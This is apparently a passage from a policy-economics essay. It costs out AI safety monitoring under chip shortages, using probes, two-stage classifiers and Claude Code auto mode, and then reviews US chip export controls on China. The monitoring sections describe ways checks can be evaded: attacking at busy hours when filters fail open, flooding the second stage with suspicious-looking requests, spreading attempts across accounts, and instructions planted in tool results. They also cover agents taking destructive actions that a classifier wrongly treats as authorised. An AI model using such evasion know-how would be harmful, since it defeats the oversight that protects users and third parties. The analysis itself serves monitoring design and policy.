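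Most of the figures are for conversations, but the heaviest use now comes from agents. When Anthropic compared its probe with other classifiers on recorded attacks, it cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, less than a quarter the length of a typical coding request in the SemiAnalysis sessions. The probe would still use little compute on longer records. But if longer records trigger more alarms, or if the second-stage classifier has to read each record from the beginning, the overhead for agents could be well above 1%. Comparing companies properly would require knowing how large their monitors are and how many tokens those monitors read and write for each token served, with separate figures for chats and agents.

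## Setting a monitoring budget when capacity is short

The same safety check can cost a developer several times as much during a shortage as when chips are easy to get. A developer with spare chips pays only for the computation. When capacity is sold out, running the check means losing the revenue from answers that customers would have bought.

### What monitoring costs when chips are sold out

Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 shows how large the difference can be. The company spent $5.6 billion on compute and earned $11.6 billion, according to Forlini. Assume that half of the compute served customers, that this half was sold out around the clock, and that revenue is proportional to the number of answers served. If Anthropic added checks with an overhead of 10% and could get more chips at its usual price, it would pay

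extra compute = $2.8 billion × 0.10 = $280 million

If it could not get more chips, it would have to run the checks on the ones it had and serve fewer customers:

lost sales = $11.6 billion × 0.10 ÷ 1.10 = about $1.05 billion

All three assumptions are generous. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that less than a third of its compute served customers. Using a third lowers the compute bill to about $190 million but doesn't change lost sales. Subscribers bring in about a fifth of revenue and pay the same when their usage caps tighten, so leaving them out lowers lost sales to about $830 million. Chips are also rarely sold out at night. If the shortage covered only the hours that bring in a quarter of sales, the loss would be about $260 million, slightly less than the compute bill.

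A developer can also rent chips at short notice, but the contract prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected imply this costs two to four times as much as a long contract. The $280 million would then become roughly $600 million to $1.2 billion, so renting might save little compared with losing the sales.

Both costs had risen by the third quarter, when Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and, according to Sacra, spent $9.9 billion on compute. Under the same assumptions, it would have spent $490 million on extra compute or lost $1.5 billion in sales. Paying for the extra compute would have nearly doubled that quarter's operating loss of $567 million.

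### Screening everything and escalating a little

The checks that need the least computation can run on every request, even at midday. An activation probe adds almost none, and *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) studies classifiers light enough for ordinary processors, which would leave the AI chips free for users. But such light checks miss many disguised attacks, as Kramár and colleagues found with Google's probes.

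A developer can therefore use a first check that takes little compute to decide which requests get a second, more compute-intensive one, as Anthropic does. Suppose the first check adds 1% to serving compute and escalates 2% of traffic. The second check, a full-size copy of the served model that reads the whole exchange, would add 75% if it ran on all traffic. The total is 1% + 0.02 × 75% = 2.5%. If the first check flags 95% of attacks and the second confirms 90% of those, together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

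The table compares this with simpler policies, using Anthropic's second-quarter revenue and assuming that capacity is always sold out.

| Policy | Overhead | Attacks caught | Lost sales in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size monitor on everything | 75% | 90% | $5.0 billion |
| Two stages | 2.5% | 85.5% | $280 million |
| First stage alone, refusing all it flags | 1% | 95% | $115 million |
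| Full-size monitor on a random 5% | 3.75% | 4.5% | $420 million |

Used alone, the first stage refuses the 2% of requests it flags, almost all of which are harmless. It looks best only if those refusals aren't counted. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks, and the first stage flags 95 of them along with about 19,900 harmless requests. The second stage uses nearly all its compute to clear those harmless requests.

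The detection rates Anthropic measured for its coding agent, Claude Code, are close to those in the example. In the agent's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks risky actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first answers yes or no with a single token, and the second reasons in words about whatever the first flags. Both stages read the same text, so the second can reuse almost all of the first's cache.

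On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, because it confirmed about 89% of the dangerous actions the first had flagged. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

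Including the first stage's score in the final verdict may reduce such losses. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the final score for an escalated exchange weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the larger classifier's at 0.45. They found that a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so one can correct the other.

### Sampling and waiting for quiet hours

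Checking a random sample is a poor way to stop a single attack but a reasonable way to find someone who keeps trying. If a developer samples a share s of requests and the monitor recognises a share d of the attacks it reads, the chance of catching at least one of k attempts is

1 − (1 − s × d)^k

The table uses the full-size monitor from before, with d = 90%.

| Share sampled | Overhead | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
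|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75% | 0.9% | 9% | 36% |
| 5% | 3.75% | 4.5% | 37% | 90% |
| 20% | 15% | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% |

The formula treats attempts as independent and assumes that the developer can link them to one person. An attacker who makes one attempt from each of 50 accounts exposes only one account when caught. A disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again, so more attempts add little to the chance of detection.

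A random sample can also reveal attacks that the first stage misses, but only slowly. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the first stage misses 5% of attacks, it misses five attacks per million requests. A 1% sample would find about one of these in every 22 million requests, so only a very busy service would learn much from it.

Developers can put off some checks until night, when more chips are idle. This works for reviews that lead to closing an account or improving a classifier, but not for checks on an agent that is about to delete a database, because the harm would be done before the review began. If a developer lends its idle serving chips to researchers, night-time reviews also delay their experiments. And by night the server has probably discarded the agent's KV cache, so a monitor that could have shared it has to read the record from the beginning.

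### Which tools and users need more

Claude Code reduces monitoring by sending only some actions to the classifier. The agent can read files, search them and edit those inside the user's project without a classifier check, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to undo. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A probe that uses little compute also scans what tools return, in case a web page or file contains instructions planted by an attacker.

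This can leave harmful code in the project undetected, because the classifier checks code the agent writes there only if the agent then tries to run it. Agents that delegate work need extra checks. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the second agent, so a task that the user never approved can appear authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when an agent hands over a task and again when it gets the result back.

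Developers can also check trusted customers less. Microsoft, for example, let approved customers turn off the content filters on its Azure OpenAI service. Lighter checking saves compute on customers who rarely cause harm, but it misses stolen accounts and agents that a malicious web page has hijacked. A sensible budget would cut checks on a known customer's text before checks on what that customer's agent can delete, publish or pay for.

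### How monitoring fails under load

An overloaded monitor can fail open, letting unchecked requests through, or fail closed, holding them back. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* warned Azure customers that if the filter was down or too slow, the request would "still complete without content filtering". The response would contain an error message, so customers could count these cases and see whether they rose at busy hours. If 10% of checks timed out, the two-stage system above would catch 77% of attacks instead of 85.5%. An attacker who chose busy hours, or made requests long enough to slow the filter, could evade the system more often than this average implies.

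A developer might also drop checks on purpose at peak load. Customers would see no error, and service might even get faster. The change would appear in the developer's own records as fewer tokens monitored per token served during busy hours, though a daily average could hide it.

According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code's auto mode doesn't approve an action when its classifier's model is overloaded, so the agent has to try again or continue with work that needs no check. The shortage then stalls tasks, which gives users a reason to turn the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks.

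False alarms can overload the second stage even when total traffic is normal. If a developer sizes that stage for 2% of traffic and the first stage flags 6%, the second stage can check only a third of the flagged requests. If the rest pass unchecked, the system catches 28.5% of attacks. In one test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, a badly chosen threshold for toxic content sent most cases to the slowest stage, yet the average delay rose only from 59 to 75 milliseconds. The share of traffic escalated is therefore a better warning sign than average delay. Attackers could also cause this overload by flooding a service with harmless requests that look suspicious.

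Traffic can also move to companies that don't monitor. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that rules aimed at the big cloud companies leave open-weight models on other hosts ungoverned. Fine-tuning can also disable safeguards inside a model, though a host can still check its inputs and outputs. The move to unmonitored hosts is the hardest failure to notice, because the original developer sees fewer flagged requests and may conclude that its safeguards are working when the people who sent those requests have gone elsewhere.

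### Will companies cut back on monitoring?

Some people expect scarcity and competition to reduce monitoring. Customers notice a tighter cap or a slower answer, but they rarely know how much compute went into checking the answer. A company that monitors less can serve more people with the same chips, and its rivals may feel they have to follow. Cunningham and colleagues give this argument some support when they write that a 23% overhead and high refusal rate limited the "deployment viability" of Anthropic's first classifiers.

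The opposing view is that monitoring now costs too little to be worth cutting. Anthropic puts the extra compute for its newer classifiers at about 1%. On the assumptions above, that would have cost $28 million in compute or $115 million in lost sales in the second quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts lowered the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so either amount is small next to what Anthropic already gives up to compete. Anthropic also responded to the high overhead of its first system by building a more efficient one instead of abandoning the checks.

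Monitoring can help a company sell more. Anthropic says auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, though the people who chose it may already have been more productive. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the tokens the classifier uses. Subscribers no longer save money by avoiding the checks, but Anthropic now bears the whole cost.

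Without automatic monitoring, the person overseeing an agent has often stopped paying attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with real projects. Even so, a company that cut this monitoring could not count on its users to replace it.

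### Long agent tasks

The 1% figure is most convincing for chats that a company screens for a few dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. An agent can do serious damage without mentioning any of these subjects, for instance by deleting the wrong files. Recognising such damage requires knowing what the user asked for.

Claude Code's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, which reduces its work. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which could mislead it into a bad decision, and tool results, which could contain planted instructions. Suppose this makes its record a tenth as long as the agent's. For a typical request in the SemiAnalysis coding sessions, a classifier with a cache would then read about 480 new tokens, against the agent's 4,800. If both models used the same compute per token, the overhead would be 10%. Without a cache, the classifier would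 have to read 8,800 tokens, and the overhead would be about 180%. The real overhead should be lower because many actions skip the classifier. Anthropic calls the extra tokens per action "small" but gives no number.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks. One catch among many attempts may be enough to identify a malicious account, but preventing damage may require catching every attempt. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, an agent that attempts five dangerous actions has a 61% chance of getting at least one past the monitor.

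Using only the first stage, which takes little compute, would also interrupt long tasks often. Claude Code stops and asks the user after 20 blocked actions in a session. At the first stage's false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions. At the full system's 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. The second stage uses more compute, but it helps make long unattended work possible.

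The longest tasks can exceed what the classifier can read. Auto mode then goes back to asking the user about each action it would have checked, or ends the task if no user is present. Shortening the record avoids this, but may remove the instruction that shows whether an action was authorised.

More compute doesn't solve every problem. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it found did more harm than good.

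Scarcity is therefore a minor threat to chat monitoring and a more serious threat to agent monitoring. If thorough checks on agents used 10% of capacity instead of 1%, a sold-out developer could gain about a billion dollars a quarter by dropping them. Developers will be less tempted to do so if customers would refuse to run an unmonitored agent, but customers have less reason to refuse when the harm would fall on someone else.

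### Disclosure, reserved capacity and legal duties

Developers could publish their monitoring overhead, which would at least make large cuts visible. But judging them by overhead alone would reward waste. Anthropic's newer classifiers, for example, use far less compute than its first ones and seem to protect better. A more useful report would also give the share of requests that went unchecked at the busiest hour, the share the first stage escalated, and the miss rate on a test that outsiders run. Developers could publish the hourly figures late, or give them only to a regulator, so that attackers don't learn when the fewest requests are checked.

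Reserving capacity would address failures at peak load more directly. In the two-stage example, monitoring takes 2.5% on average but 4% if the first stage escalates twice as much traffic as usual. A developer could reserve 4% and let experiments use the idle part until monitoring needs it, which would waste far less capacity than leaving those chips idle. A fixed share could soon be too high or too low as monitors and attacks change, so a better rule might be to accept requests only as fast as the monitors can check them. Users would then wait longer at busy times, but nobody could get an unchecked answer by sending a request at those times.

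Legal minimums for monitoring could reduce competitive pressure, since a company would lose fewer customers by monitoring if its rivals had to do it too. Ansari finds that the training-compute thresholds in the EU and in the revoked US order, like the comparable benchmarks in Britain, place no duty on inference. He judges that 15 of 20 possible ways to govern inference already have a commercial technical basis, but that none is adequate against a state that runs its own models and wants to avoid oversight. Checking every request also raises more privacy concerns than reporting a training run.

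The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting a minimum duty. Companies can meet their AI Act obligations by following it, or show compliance another way. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), recognises that appropriate measures will often have to be "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories also acknowledge that it is important to continuously assess whether their safeguards work. A company that stopped using a known, affordable monitor whenever chips ran short would struggle to justify that under either principle.

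The code lists monitoring of inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard and calls for companies to give the staff responsible for these risks enough computing resources, but it doesn't specify how much is enough. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its strictest obligations. Those obligations apply to the model's provider, so they may not cover a small host that runs someone else's model. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

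The companies' own frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, not to a share of compute. Anthropic warned investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatic acceleration in AI progress caused by AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that meeting this definition could trigger extra safety rules. If those rules require more monitoring, Anthropic will need compute for it while its automated research and its customers are competing for the same chips.

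## What chip export controls do to a country's inference capacity

A government can limit how much AI another country runs by restricting the chips that companies sell there, as the United States has done with China since October 2022. For the first two years, the US rules mainly limited how fast a chip could do arithmetic. Training a model and reading prompts depend on that speed, but writing answers depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip that was much worse than an H100 for training but slightly better for writing answers.

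### From the H100 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, measures a chip's arithmetic speed as its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip can work with numbers of several sizes, its total processing performance (TPP) is the highest value that any of those sizes gives. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

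| Rule | What it measured | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed and chip-to-chip links | Blocked the H100, allowed the H800 |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic speed, total and per square millimetre | Blocked the H800, allowed the H20 |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth of memory sold separately | Made it harder for China to build AI chips |
| January 2025 | Total arithmetic speed of the chips in each country | None, because BIS never enforced it |
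| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip links | Stopped H20 sales for three months |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth | Allowed some H200 sales |
| November 2026 | Arithmetic speed that Chinese companies use remotely | Requires licences for data centres abroad |

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that had both a TPP, a measure of arithmetic speed, of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). In China, Nvidia sold the H800, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Slow links mainly hinder training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

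In October 2023, BIS dropped the test for links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also restricted slower chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, so that buyers couldn't combine many small chips into a fast one. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below the limit of 3.2 for chips that slow. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had samples ready within weeks of the rule, and calculated that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

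### What the H20 can and cannot do

The specifications below come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
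| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 in training, if arithmetic were the only limit.

For inference, the comparison depends on the stage. Epoch AI's method for Kimi K2.6 can be applied to a server with eight of either chip. The model's weights fill 500 gigabytes, which leaves 140 gigabytes for KV caches on the H100 server and 268 on the H20 server. Dividing the operations in each job by the server's arithmetic speed, and the data it has to read by its memory bandwidth, gives these results at the advertised speeds:

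| Job, on eight chips | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a new 8,000-token input | 0.04 s | 0.24 s |
| Read a new 128,000-token input | 1.5 s | 10 s |
| Read the same input with 95% already cached | 0.13 s | 0.85 s |
| Only write answers, 100 users | 5,100 tokens/s | 6,000 tokens/s |
| Only write answers, as many users as useful | 20,000 tokens/s | 17,000 tokens/s |
| Read and write, as many users as useful | 20,000 tokens/s | 3,300 tokens/s |

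The last three rows assume 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. With 100 users, the H20 server generates output 19% faster than the H100 server, equal to its advantage in memory bandwidth. With several hundred users, it loses its speed advantage because using Kimi's compressed cache requires extra arithmetic. If the server also has to process the prompts, it generates only a sixth as much output as the H100 server.

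A limit on arithmetic speed therefore restricts much of inference, but not decode. Operators can partly get around the limit by reading prompts on faster chips and writing answers on H20s, since many data centres already separate the two stages. But for requests of this length, one H100 server could read prompts for fewer than two H20 servers, so the operator would still need many restricted chips. Caching helps more, cutting the H20's delay from ten seconds to less than one when 95% of a long input is in the cache, as is typical for coding agents. The H20 server can also hold the caches of 59 sessions of 128,000 tokens each, compared with 31 on the H100 server.

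A test reported by BestHub fits this pattern. When handling 16 requests at once, a single H20 ran a 13-billion-parameter model 1.1 times as fast as an H100, although users waited longer for the first token. A batch that small would not reach the limit of the H20's computing power, so the test favours the H20.

### Memory enters the rules

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* restricted standalone sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. This affected Chinese chip designers more than buyers of Nvidia's chips, because the H20 came with its memory attached.

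From April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to export the H20 itself. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, so this time the government was restricting the features that made the chip good at inference. Three months later, the Trump administration let sales resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

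In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to sales of the H200, which shares the H20's strength in decode but not its weakness in prefill. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications, in place of a presumption of refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

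Few H200 chips reached China at first. According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressured staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s under Chinese import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's US allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

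Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the third quarter. It then stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. At an assumed $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion buys about 90,000 H200s. Together, those chips have 0.8% of the arithmetic speed of the Blackwell racks Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but 1.6% of their memory bandwidth. A government that counted only arithmetic speed would underestimate the chips' value for decode by about half.

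By early December 2026, Nvidia was selling no Hopper chips to China, but the United States hadn't banned the H200 again. BIS's November rule is about remote access, and none of its main changes withdraws the January policy. China had also refused most of the H200s it could have bought. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

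### How short of capacity are Chinese developers?

Several Chinese companies have said they lacked chips to serve customers. In February 2025, after its R1 model suddenly became popular, DeepSeek stopped selling API credit for almost three weeks because its servers were short of capacity. In November 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could not add servers fast enough to keep up with orders, and Tencent said it would spend less on equipment than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Z.ai limited daily sales of its coding subscription in January 2026 and raised the price by at least 30% the next month.

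Tencent's statement is the best evidence that controls were to blame, because the company had the money and could not spend it. The limits at DeepSeek and Z.ai are weaker evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which can buy any chip on the market, also paused sign-ups and tightened caps when demand surged. Moonshot's developers wrote in November 2025 that they had fewer and weaker chips than American companies, but they were talking about training. All these statements also date from before the first large H200 deliveries, so they provide little evidence about the situation in late 2026.

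Yet Chinese models are close to the best American ones. On December 3, 2026, AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The real gap is probably larger, because American developers have stronger models that they haven't released, and benchmarks may overstate the ability of a model that does worse on long tasks.

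The gap in computing power is much wider. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, which is about thirty times as much per person. If the amount of computing power were all that mattered, Chinese models should be more than three months behind.

### Do controls limit use more than development?

One explanation is that a chip shortage affects users before it affects research. A developer needs a certain amount of research to keep up with its rivals, regardless of how many customers it has. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for customers. If controls reduce its total to 70 and it protects its research, only 10 units remain for customers, so a 30% cut in compute reduces its serving capacity by 75%. On this view, export controls would limit China's ability to deploy models widely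 more than its ability to build them.

How much this matters depends on what people use AI for. The number of chips a country needs is roughly

chips = requests per second × operations per request ÷ (65% × operations per second per chip)

where 65% is the efficiency that Epoch AI measured. The table applies this to a model like Kimi K2.6, with use spread evenly over the day and no caching. China's total is taken as 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the chips that Epoch AI counted as running worldwide at the end of 2025.

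| Use in China | H100-equivalents needed | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 1,000-token answers a day for all 1.4 billion people | 90,000 | 6% |
| Agents for 10 million workers, at Meta's average use | 225,000 | 14% |
| Agents for 10 million workers, at Apple's limit | 5.6 million | 350% |

China had enough chips in 2025 to give everyone a chatbot, even if peak demand were several times the average. It could also have supported a moderate number of agents, although research, advertising systems and other work already occupied many of the chips. Caching would considerably reduce the figures for agents, but the last row would still be more than China could spare. Export controls therefore probably restrict heavy use of agents while barely affecting ordinary chat.

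Accounts from Chinese companies differ on whether research or serving customers loses out more. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' demand took up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Z.ai and MiniMax, however, used most of their compute for R&D in 2025. Extra chips would probably have gone to research at Alibaba and might have done so at the other two. Export controls limited development as well as inference at all three companies.

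The three-month gap is also weak evidence that controls don't hinder training, because Chinese developers may have trained on chips the controls were meant to deny them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, said this may have happened at data centres outside China. Training is in one respect easier to move abroad than serving, because a developer needs the chips for a few months rather than for as long as it has customers.

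The distinction between building and deploying models may also matter less over time, because training and research use more and more inference. A country short of inference capacity would therefore fall behind in building models as well as in using them.

Part of China's shortage of inference capacity in late 2026 was Beijing's choice, because it refused most H200s. That refusal is harder to reconcile with a severe shortage. If serving capacity were China's most urgent problem, turning away one of the best inference chips it could legally get would do serious harm. The government may have accepted a few years of scarcity to build a stronger chip industry, or it may have judged that domestic chips were already good enough for most of the work.

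### Smuggled chips, rented chips and home-made chips

Export controls reduce a country's capacity only if it can't get computing power some other way. The most direct way is smuggling. The Information has described over $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China that one businesswoman's ties to the company made possible. That is almost three times the licensed Hopper sales of the third quarter. Smuggled chips are less suited to serving customers than to research, because the buyer can't count on repairs, spare parts or further deliveries.

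Renting chips abroad appears to have been more important. From 2009, BIS held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a chip in Malaysia that it wasn't allowed to import. Selling chips to Chinese companies' foreign branches, however, had required a licence since November 2023, as BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Quartz (2026) explains that the guidance was prompted by the question of whether Chinese AI companies had bought advanced chips through operations in countries like Malaysia.

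The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the new limits on remote access will reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year. Licensed Hopper sales at their third-quarter rate would have come to less than $10 billion a year. If the Jefferies estimate is roughly right, Chinese companies were getting several times as much new capacity from rented chips as from licensed imports, and the figure of 1.6 million H100-equivalents understates what they could use. Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, expects other customers to buy the chips instead.

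Chinese chips are Beijing's preferred alternative, and James reports that they already dominate the Chinese market. The United States has also tried to limit their production and use. When it revised the rules in October 2023, it blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and required foundries to get a licence before shipping them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking US law, the same firm reports in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

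The 2024 limits on memory may matter more for inference than any of these measures. A Chinese designer can make up for slow arithmetic by using more chips, but each chip needs high-bandwidth memory to decode quickly. Three companies outside China make most of the world's supply, so China has to expand its own production or use its stockpile. Until it can make enough memory, the controls will limit its inference capacity even if its factories can make all the logic chips it needs.

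Better software lets a country serve more people with the same chips. Kimi's compressed cache, for example, lets a server hold many more long sessions. Chinese developers have had an especially strong reason to develop such methods. But Moonshot and DeepSeek publish theirs, so American companies can use them too, and the gap in capacity between the two countries closes little.

Chinese developers can also let other companies run their models. When an American company hosts Moonshot's Kimi, it uses American chips, and Moonshot reaches users it could not have served itself. Export controls therefore do little to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad, although the host collects most of the revenue. The controls affect users in China more. Ord argues that open-weight models become less valuable when good results take a lot of inference, because users must pay for the compute themselves. The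 same applies to stolen weights, since a thief saves the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model.

Gupta and Reddie object more broadly that controls on powerful chips are meant to protect national security, but many military uses of AI need little computing power. Ukraine's forces run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese dataset for recognising radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers could also be used to train a system without a large data centre. If those are the dangers that matter, reducing a country's inference capacity will not prevent them. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks by large numbers of capable agents, which would need a lot of inference.

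### Limiting bandwidth or total quantity

A limit on arithmetic missed the H20, but a memory bandwidth limit below 4,000 gigabytes per second per chip would block both it and the H200. The January 2026 ceiling of 6,500 allows the H20 (4,000) and the H200 (4,800) and excludes the chips in a GB200 rack (8,000). Under a lower ceiling, a buyer could still combine more of the slower chips, because decode speed depends on the total bandwidth of all the chips that share the model. Chinese customers would pay for more hardware and electricity per token, but could reach a similar total bandwidth if enough chips were on sale.

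When BIS limits memory bandwidth, it counts bandwidth to DRAM, the separate memory chips around a processor. Designs like Groq's instead use much faster memory built into the processor, which a rule that counts only DRAM would miss. The January policy avoids this problem for now because it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

Quantity caps stop buyers from simply ordering more chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have set them for most of the world. Under its rules, close allies could buy freely, China and other countries of concern could buy almost nothing, and every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count towards the quota. According to Wiley's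 *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a single recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies that met extra conditions got their own allocations, and chips bought under these didn't count towards the host country's quota, according to the bureau's guidance.

By the same arithmetic as for China, 50,000 H100s could give ten answers a day to almost 800 million people, more than the population of any country with a quota except India. The same chips could support agents for only about 2 million workers at Meta's average, or 90,000 at Apple's limit. The caps would hardly have affected chatbots, but they could have held back the spread of agents in countries that aren't US adversaries.

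A cap measured in TPP also limits inference only loosely. A GB300 uses 3.8 times as much of the quota as an H100 but scores about 25 times as high on Epoch AI's index for agent workloads. A country that used its whole quota on GB300s would therefore get more than six times the agent capacity of one that used it on H100s. To limit inference capacity more tightly, a government would also have to count memory, bandwidth and the links between chips, and revise the formula as designs change.

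BIS never tested the idea. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the framework, which the Commerce Department called burdensome for industry and harmful to diplomacy. The framework remained in the regulations until November 2026. In the meantime, the US Government Accountability Office examined in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) whether the announcement was subject to review by Congress.

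The January policy also caps total shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. China therefore gets fewer of any one chip than the United States, but the cap depends on past American purchases rather than on how much inference China could do with the chips. As American buyers stop buying the H200 and move to newer chips, the cap on H200 shipments to China stops rising.

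### Cloud access and American buyers

The November 2026 rule is the first to cover chips that Chinese companies rent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to treat remote use more like physical shipment. The House of Representatives had already passed a Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January, according to Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

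BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies' data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue doing so.

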